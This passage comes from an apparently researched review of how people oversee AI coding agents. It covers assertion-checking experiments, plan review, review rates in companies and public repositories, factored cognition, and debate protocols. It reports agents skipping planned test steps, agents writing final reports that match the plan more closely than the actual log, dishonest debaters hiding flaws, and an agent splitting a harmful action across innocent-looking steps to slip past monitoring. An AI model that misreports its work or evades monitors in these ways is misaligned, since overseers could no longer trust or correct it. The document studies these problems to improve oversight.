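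People rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (the catch rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). About half of the assertions were wrong, so the rarity of errors, a major factor in vigilance research, can't explain the misses. If a team started with equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions and kept only those that people accepted, about 41% of the remaining assertions would still be wrong.

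The largest gap was for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so it expected [1, 1] and would have rejected a correct program. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. Participants were not always too trusting. For a function about matching brackets, 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

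People took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it. They didn't have to repair anything, so these times are better evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that catching an error takes more work than missing it.

Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy. When a comment left out one of the conditions, people judged less accurately than with an exact comment and felt more confident than with no comment. Programming experience made no detectable difference, whereas skill did in *Looks Fine to Me*. Perhaps skill helps more when people have to invent a test than when they only have to judge a line, but both studies relied on people's own reports of their experience or skill.

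Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had tried an example that made it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. If programmers mostly look for a failing example once they are suspicious, they have little reason to look for one when code looks fine and passes its tests. This would explain why so many checks in *Looks Fine to Me* stayed generic.

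The assertions came from older OpenAI models and described single functions. Larger programs would probably make the task harder, but newer models would make fewer mistakes.

### What to ask for besides approval

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* handed in their code when they were satisfied with it. A checkpoint that required only approval would have recorded 71 approvals in the silent-defect tasks, 43 for faulty code. The record would not have distinguished participants who tested a refund from those who reran the example. Showing the test result beside the approval button could make the problem worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a passed test can speed up approval even when the risk lies in something the test doesn't cover.

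At a better checkpoint, reviewers would have to say what they tested and what result they expected. None of these studies tried that, but an older experiment came close. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers which of five suggested programs was correct, if any. One was correct, and the other four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time, and 84% of the time when they first had to say whether two example results were right. The tool also removed suggestions that contradicted their answers, so part of the gain came from having fewer programs to check.

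In a third version, participants had to supply the results themselves. Success was 64%, not significantly better than 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everybody who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 correctly agreed with it. When people had to fill in the answer, half wrote 3. Some of those who agreed with 0 might therefore also have agreed with 3. Asking reviewers for the expected result is harder on them, but it can expose misunderstandings that would stay hidden if they only had to agree with an answer.

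In the database move, suppose the agent stops after step 11 and correctly reports that both machines hold the same number of customers. That would satisfy most people, but the telephone numbers have lost their leading zeros. The checkpoint could ask the reviewer to name something the copying might have damaged, choose a customer whose record would show it, and write down what the record should contain before looking at the new machine. A reviewer who thinks of telephone numbers will find the error within a minute. If the reviewer thinks only of names and misses it, the written answers will at least show that nobody checked the telephone numbers.

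## Plans and reviews in working software teams

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents at work. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so some of the habits may be specific to that company. The interviews describe how people treat plans when they have to deal with the results themselves, but they can't give a catch rate because nobody planted errors in the developers' work.

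### Drafting plans and cutting up tasks

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code. They questioned its draft plan, asking, for example, why it had two classes when one might be enough. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial lines and gave them to the agent as a guide. They put in this effort early partly because a design is easier to change than finished code.

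They also divided large tasks into pieces that had few side effects and that they could test separately. One developer said that an agent has little room for error when it writes a single function with a known input and output. In the Delft experiment, the agent divided the work and people judged the pieces, whereas these developers chose the pieces themselves with the tests in mind. That may help with the main problem in *Looks Fine to Me*, where most people who missed a defect had never tested anything relevant to it.

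But parts of a project can each pass their own tests and still not fit together. The same developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it could make an important technical decision in one part, forget it, and decide differently hours later in another.

Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning during a run, and the others only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. Redirecting the agent could also waste time. One developer found that it didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Zhou and colleagues assume that an agent can resume from its first wrong step, so their checkpoint schedule would save less time if corrections often failed this way.

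### When the plan stands in for the work

After a run, several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This developer also said the end result was what mattered, so the plan may not have been their only check. Relying on the plan is attractive because it is much shorter than the resulting code.

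Reviewing a plan fails when the agent doesn't follow it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which an agent had to fix faults in real software. The standard instructions gave the agent a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and test the change. In one run, the agent read files for three steps, changed the code in the fourth, and submitted the change without reproducing the fault or testing the change. The fault remained, but someone who had read only the plan would have believed that the agent had run both tests.

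Liu and colleagues score how well a run follows the plan by combining three fractions:

Compliance = (share of phases covered × share of phases first reached in the right order × penalty for work outside the plan)^(1/3)

The run above covered two of the four phases, in the right order, and apparently did nothing outside the plan, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. A run that skipped only the final test would score 0.83, so a run can score fairly high even when it omits the step that matters most to a reviewer.

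Compliance varied between models and was 13% lower on a harder set of tasks. Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake, since some models adapted to the difficulty of the problem. But following the standard plan was associated with more successful repairs, and repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved results. The four models were small or are now old, and the plan was a general one that came with the agent. A current agent might more closely follow a detailed plan that it had drafted with a developer.

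A reviewer might hope that the agent's final report would reveal any departure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, logs and reports from 5,851 real coding sessions. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated whether a report resembled the plan more than the log:

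Repair = share of the report found in order in the plan − share of the report found in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, then reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log, so the repair score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The further the agent departed from the plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan compared with the log, although reports in general were not closer to the plan. Reports are therefore least reliable for checking whether the agent followed the plan when it has departed furthest from it, which is when reviewers most need that check. Reports also mentioned only about one action in 11. That isn't a fault by itself, because sessions averaged 65 actions and reviewers don't want to read about every opened file.

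The study doesn't show how often reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an AI model judge whether the log supported each claim. In a sample of 99 claims checked by hand, the model accepted 66 and a person accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The study's six types of action are also too coarse to reveal some departures. In the database move, comparing a thousand records instead of all of them would still count as running a command.

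The developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues about three other shortcuts:

- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they guaranteed that the tests were good.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in the programming language Go a month after knowing none of it, having read every line and decided that they "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

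Not every developer took these shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where an error would do little harm. The interviews can't show whether developers were generally good at judging which code needed close review, or how many errors got through.

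### From plan to merged change at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking program Jira, built a coding agent called HULA for its own engineers, who review its plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which ran on GPT-4. An engineer picks a task, and HULA lists the files it would change and how. The engineer can edit this plan or ask for a new one. HULA writes code only after the engineer approves the plan, and the engineer reviews the code before opening a pull request for colleagues to review.

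Atlassian had offered HULA to 2,600 staff by mid-September 2024. Over two months, engineers used it on 663 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
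| Team merged the change | 56 | 59% | 8% |

About one approved plan in eight led to a merged change. The largest drop came after HULA had written the code, when engineers left 281 tasks without opening a pull request through the tool. Some of those plans may have been fine, since the code may have been bad or the engineer may only have been trying out a new tool. Engineers could also move the code to a separate branch and finish it by hand, so some of the 281 may still have been useful.

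The 82% approval rate doesn't mean that 82% of the plans were correct. An engineer who approved a plan was only agreeing to let HULA write code that they could throw away, so it can be sensible to approve a doubtful plan and see the result. The rate also counts tasks rather than versions of a plan, so a plan that an engineer rewrote three times could still count as one approval. For the same reason, it isn't directly comparable with the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject.

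Other figures suggest that many of HULA's plans were poor. Before the release, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested HULA without human help on 369 completed Atlassian tasks. On average, it identified only 30% of the files that the engineers had changed, and it named exactly the right files for 15% of the tasks. On a public set of tasks with longer descriptions, the figures were 86% and 84%. A plan that leaves out a file is missing a step. Engineers who used HULA may have added many of the missing files before approving its plans, but Atlassian's published rates don't include how often they edited a plan.

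Atlassian surveyed 109 users, all of whom had reached the coding stage at least once and so had approved a plan. Of these, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task, and 33% agreed that the code solved it. 54% disagreed that the code was free of defects and met requirements such as speed or security. Several said it was hard to go back and change an earlier stage, which could make it hard to fix a plan whose flaws become obvious only in the code.

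Atlassian had no easy way to tell which plans were right. In a follow-up paper, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents: Challenges and Future Directions*, Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2025) explain that writing tests for ordinary company tasks is laborious and running them is slow and expensive. Atlassian therefore also had an AI model score how closely HULA's code resembled the engineers' own, but the scores fluctuated too much to detect small improvements. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a task may have several good solutions. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests, which shows that engineers found HULA useful but not how many flawed plans they caught.

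### A company that doubled its output

HULA's engineers had a few hundred plans to review between them, while reviewers at another company faced a much larger volume of finished code. In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

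The company roughly reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

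These percentages are easy to misread because they fell while the total number of pull requests grew. The next table applies them to 100 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 310 after it. The results are approximate because the starting figures may come from slightly different months.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
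| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but nearly 90% of the additional pull requests got no written comment from a person. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Half of all pull requests already received such an approval before the change, and a reviewer may have nothing to write after reading carefully and finding no problems. But it seems unlikely that all the additional code needed so little discussion.

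The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it would probably have risen if reviewers were now missing many more errors. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than comparable changes without the label, which suggests that reviewers weren't approving AI code with little scrutiny.

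He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Teams revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so unnoticed defects don't affect the revert rate. By April 2026, however, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold with the use of AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, which is some evidence that quality fell. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new.

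The revert rate could have stayed steady even if human review had been useful. AI reviewers may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found, since the best agents now find many bugs that human reviewers miss. Yang and colleagues still conclude from their benchmark that agents aren't ready to replace people, and they recommend careful human review for large, mixed changes. The company's records can't separate the effect of AI review from that of code quality, because both changed at about the same time.

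### Review rates in public repositories

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI. It identified AI-written pull requests from traces such as a coding agent's signature. Many tools leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use also includes some AI-written code. The table excludes 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter.

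| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows follow from the published totals, and they change how the second row should be read. Comments per line fell by more than half even where nobody detected AI, but about two thirds of that fall came from larger pull requests rather than fewer comments on each one. AI-written pull requests also got as many comments as the others. The code-review experiments showed that people find fewer defects in large changes, so this isn't entirely reassuring. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers may have good reason to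 skip.

The lower review rate for AI-written changes also depends on how repositories are weighted. Over the whole period from October 2025, the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests (78.1% against 78.2% in June 2026). It therefore seems to come from projects with many pull requests per contributor, rather than from reviewers treating AI-written code differently.

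Humans reviewed about 20% of the merged pull requests from the 42 high-volume accounts in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024. Much of this decline reflects a change in which projects the accounts worked on, since the rate was still 44% in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so the pull requests weren't necessarily written by AI.

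*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in another set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

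### How a caught error would appear in the records

Suppose one of HULA's plans leaves out the file that handles refunds. The deployment figures would show one approval whether the engineer added the missing file before approving the plan or approved it without noticing the gap. Atlassian could at least count the repairs by comparing the first version of each plan with the approved one.

An engineer who caught an error in a plan could tell an interviewer what gave it away, which no log records. However, people can't describe errors they never noticed. Interviews can explain how errors might slip through, but they can't establish how often this happens.

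In a repository, a comment that a change breaks refunds counts the same as a request to rename a variable. To estimate a catch rate, researchers would have to read the comments and count those that identified a real fault. They would then have to trace later bug fixes back to the changes that caused them:

Estimated catch rate = faults that reviewers identified / (faults that reviewers identified + faults found later)

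This estimate would still be too high, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Planted errors would avoid that problem.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, in which an independent auditor would pick a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. In their invented example, a team's program ranks experiments and passes the best one on to other teams. The team had reviewed every pull request without unusual delays. It discovered only after repeated questions from the auditor that the program fills in missing scores for experiments that stopped early, so an unfinished one could rank first. Nobody has yet tried such audits on real work. They would test whether people understand what they approved. That understanding would make an error easier to recognise, but it wouldn't guarantee that they had looked for one.

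## Factored cognition: judging one piece at a time

Factored cognition divides a hard question among many people, each of whom sees one small piece and needs to know little or nothing about the rest. Reviewers in a software team, by contrast, usually know what a change is for, even if they read only part of it. AI safety researchers took up factored cognition as a way to check AI work that is too long or too difficult for any one person to judge.

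### Why sound pieces should make a sound whole

Suppose someone uses ten claims to argue for a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, either at least one claim is false or the claims together don't imply it. A team that correctly checks every claim and the implication will therefore find the fault. If a claim is too hard to judge, the team can split it into smaller claims that together imply it, and keep splitting until each piece is small enough for one person to judge.

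The logic is sound, but someone has to find pieces that a person can judge without seeing the others, and the judges have to be right about nearly all of them. Even rare false alarms add up over many pieces, as they do over the steps of a plan, and judges who avoid them by being lenient will miss more flaws.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought (2020), a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, tested the idea with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. In an earlier experiment, in autumn 2018, it had programmers work in a relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.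 A typical problem would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The low success rate is limited evidence against the relay, because they spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, and the organisers had expected the relay to be much slower than working alone. The players also had little practice, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

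In the longest relay, the players made substantial progress on one problem over 41 turns. But one line of the program handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Every player could open that line, but ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size and find the error.

One player later recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read what others had tried. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was often not self-contained, because it required understanding both the problem and the code.

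### One step of an argument at a time

Judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* saw only a fragment of the argument, unlike the relay players, who worked one after another and each inherited all the work so far.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

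Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of the judges saw the review. If any step in an argument was rejected, the claim was rejected. On average, an argument had about four steps, and each step got between seven and eight judgements.

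Judges who saw only the main claim, with no argument, guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so general knowledge didn't help. With the arguments, the result depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgements. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 49 arguments.

| A step passes if | False claims rejected (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Practically every judge puts it above 23% | 24 | 14 |
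| About three quarters of judges put it above 50% | 16 or 17 | 12 |
| About half of the judges put it above 75% | 21 | 18 |

The 96% catch rate in the top row came with a false-alarm rate of 58%. That trade-off may be acceptable if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one, as Ought believed. Ten of the 11 claims that passed were true. But the researchers chose this rule after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new claims. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to be too trusting. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those behind false claims.

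It is also unclear whether dividing the argument helped. In an undivided version, judges saw the main claim with a few quotations and no subclaims. Under the rule that worked best for this version, 24 of 26 false claims and 16 of 25 true ones were rejected, about the same as for the divided arguments. Some judges of the divided arguments also had more text to base their decisions on. The experiment therefore shows that people who see only a fragment can detect some bad arguments, but it does not show that smaller fragments make them better at it.

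### What the judges overlooked

Nine false claims passed under the middle rule. For eight of them, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them said the reviewer was excited about the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had everything they needed to spot this gap, but the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

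In other cases, the judges lacked evidence they needed because the task had been divided. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. The clues to their age were scattered across the review, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of it.

The middle rule also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. Six involved indirect evidence, such as a paragraph that left a favourable impression of a film without any one sentence praising it. Ought proposed larger arguments with simpler steps and rebuttals in the critic's own words, but did not test these changes in the experiment.

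### Book summaries and mathematics solutions

In 2021, OpenAI used the same idea to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A person could judge each summary against the short text it was based on, without reading the book. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an early success on a realistic task.

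The method is well suited to catching errors that a person can see by comparing a summary with its immediate source. It is weaker when a detail seems trivial in chapter 2 but turns out to matter in chapter 20. The first summary may reasonably leave the detail out, and anyone who checks a later summary against the earlier ones will find that they agree.

In 2023, OpenAI had people label individual steps in a model's solutions to math problems as right, wrong or neutral. It then trained another model on about 800,000 of these labels to score solutions. When this model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

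People's judgements of steps therefore contained useful information that the final answer did not. But the percentages measure the trained model's performance, not how many wrong steps the labellers caught. Mathematics also suits step-by-step review, because the problem states what is given and a reader can usually check a step against the earlier lines, which the labellers could see.

Later developments reduced the need for both methods. Newer models can read a whole book at once, and developers now train models to do mathematics largely by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. But a plan for moving a database has no final answer to check until the agent has carried it out.

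### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

If an argument has thousands of steps, checking them all may be impractical. Debate is a proposed shortcut in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. The first divides its argument into parts, and the second attacks the part it considers weakest. They then divide that part further, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. If the second system can always find the weak part, the judge needs to check only one small claim, however long the argument is.

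*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of this method with people as debaters, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

To build such an argument for a false answer, the dishonest debater picks a related claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that A is true and that A implies the answer. Exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If A is true, it can't imply a false answer, and if A is false, the first assertion is wrong. Nobody can tell which assertion to attack without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, which gives four claims with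 one error among them, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds.

Barnes and Christiano give an example with very large numbers. A quick test can prove that such a number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by choosing some value X and claiming that the number has no factor below X and none above it. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which could take an impossible amount of computing. They think a judge could see through this trick, because the honest debater can explain that the quick test is much easier to verify. They found no similar way for a judge to detect the dishonesty in the physics arguments.

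### A hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. Before anybody checks it, there is an even chance that every step is right and an even chance that exactly one is wrong, at an unknown place. A judge examines k different steps at random and finds nothing wrong. If the judge recognises a flaw with probability r when examining the step that contains it, and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the argument is flawed is now:

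P(flawed, given no objection) = (1 − rk/100) / (2 − rk/100)

| Steps examined without an objection | Perfect judge (r = 1) | Judge who recognises 70% of flaws (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 48% |
| 50 | 33% | 39% |
| 90 | 9% | 27% |
| 100 | 0% | 23% |

Ten successful checks hardly change the odds that the argument is flawed. Even in the flawed argument, 99 of the 100 steps are right, so a judge can reasonably be 99% confident in any one of them, but that is little evidence that the whole argument is correct. The critic's honest reply, "there is a mistake somewhere, but I don't know where", is also what a dishonest critic would say about a correct argument.

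The judge can check an argument much more reliably if its conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are wrong, a perfect judge who examines ten steps of a failed argument has about a 90% chance of finding an error. If only one step is wrong, the chance is 10%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to tolerate some errors.

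Honest arguments can be long too, so distrusting every long argument isn't a good solution. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, one passed 20 steps with only one branch finished. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

A reviewer who checks steps at random has the same chance of finding one careless step in an agent's 100-step plan as one hidden on purpose. But a careless mistake may well be where an expert would look first, so a reviewer who knows databases can do much better than checking at random.

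### Putting a probability on every part

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its argument into parts. The critic, a second system called the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round human judgement settles what remains.

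Suppose the argument has 100 parts and one is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator gives every part a 1% chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly pick a true part, and can then show only that the estimate should have been 0% instead of 1%. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it exposes, so its reward is very small. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point. The prover can therefore no longer win by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

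Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still know where bugs are likely and ask for tests there, and the programmer must then supply the evidence. They prove that a suitable estimator exists and doesn't need much more computing power than the prover. The required computation grows exponentially with the number of parts an argument is divided into at once, so the protocol would divide it into a few parts at a time, over several rounds.

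The difficulty is that the estimator can also defeat a correct argument by expressing a little doubt about many parts. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it knows the answers to all the smaller questions and the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then:

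P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, so the argument concludes that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4.

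The 100-step argument is far less stable. If one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. Halving the argument at each round gives a ρ of 2 per division, but the sensitivity doubles each round, reaching 128 after seven. For an argument like this, the theory doesn't guarantee less work than checking every step.

The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it could severely limit the protocol in practice, since many technical plans depend on every step. In July 2026, they revised the definition of stability to correct an error in their main theorem. The result is purely mathematical and assumes that people judge the final pieces correctly, which Ought's judges often failed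 to do.

The idea of stability is still useful for designing plans. The database plan is unstable because a single bad step can lose the customer records once step 20 has wiped the old machine. If the company kept the old machine, switched off, for four months, it could recover from a faulty copy or an unreadable backup. It would also discover the forgotten tax program before the old data disappeared. Changing the plan this way may be easier than finding every flaw in it.

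### Flaws that no single step reveals

The flaws in the database plan differ in how much a reviewer has to see.

| Flaw | What the reviewer has to see | A question that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers lose their zeros | Step 11 | Will every value survive this step unchanged? |
| The newsletter program writes to 80,000 people | Step 17 and how the program treats new entries | What else will this step set off? |
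| Contractors can read the backup and its key | Steps 3 and 8 together | What can the contractors read at the end? |
| Orders placed during the copying are lost | The whole plan | If every subgoal is met, is anything still missing? |
| The tax program stops working | A fact about the company | Who else uses this database? |
| The agent compares only a sample of records | The log of what the agent did | Did the agent do what step 13 says? |

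The lost zeros are the only flaw a reviewer could spot from a single step without outside knowledge. A reviewer who knows the program could also spot the newsletter flaw that way. Having each person judge one step could therefore catch both flaws, and might catch them more often than having one tired person read all twenty steps.

To find flaws in combinations of steps, it is more practical to ask reviewers about the state the steps leave behind than to show them every combination. Twenty steps form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nearly all of them would be harmless. A reviewer who lists everything the contractors can read after step 8 will see both the backup and the key on the list.

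Debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments found a similar weakness. They could make a series of claims that were each correct but misleading as a whole, which left the opponent no false claim to attack. The remedy was to add a question to every argument about which answer the claims supported together, so that the opponent could attack the conclusion drawn from them.

Plan reviewers need a question like this too, because otherwise nobody is responsible for noticing what the steps leave out. Asking it may not be enough, since Ought's judges also had to decide whether subclaims added up to a conclusion, and they missed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China.

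An agent might also deliberately spread a harmful action over several steps that look innocent. In *Task Decomposition for AI Control*, Sandoval (2025) proposes giving an AI system isolated pieces of a task, which makes such an attack harder to coordinate. In early experiments on simple programming problems, the AI completed tasks less efficiently this way. Sandoval and Rushing later argued in *Factor(T,U)* (2025) that factored cognition strengthens the monitoring of untrusted AI. They aim to limit what the AI knows about the whole task, whereas human reviewers of a plan need to know more about it.

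### When an AI model divides the question

For long tasks, an AI model will often choose the pieces. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divide questions into subtasks and answer them. On average, it made about nine subtasks per question and gave people recruited online the 20% in which it had the least confidence. The model then combined all the answers.

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that people could look up. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 test questions came from eight sources.

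Splitting the task into subtasks did not help on questions about deception. In some of these, people read a conversation and had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening, which could all be answered correctly without considering whether the assistant was suspicious. A reviewer who approves a plan step by step could miss an unsafe step in the same way if asked only whether each step works.

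In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried an improved version that states the overall objective and explains why each subtask matters to it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, some of them on whether plans for robots were safe. The table compares people who judged alone with people who had subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini. Each judgement in the table is the most common answer among three people.

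| | Alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Correct when Gemini's own answer was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans recognised as unsafe | 89.7% | 84.9% |

People did slightly better overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They recognised more of the safe robot plans as safe, but fewer of the unsafe plans as unsafe. Overall accuracy, like an approval rate, can therefore improve while people catch fewer errors. The developers who reviewed split code changes also raised fewer false alarms without finding more defects.

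The comparison is limited because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements of the robot plans, so a few careful individuals could account for the five-point difference. The catch rates are also higher than in most other experiments, perhaps because the unsafe plans were described in detail.

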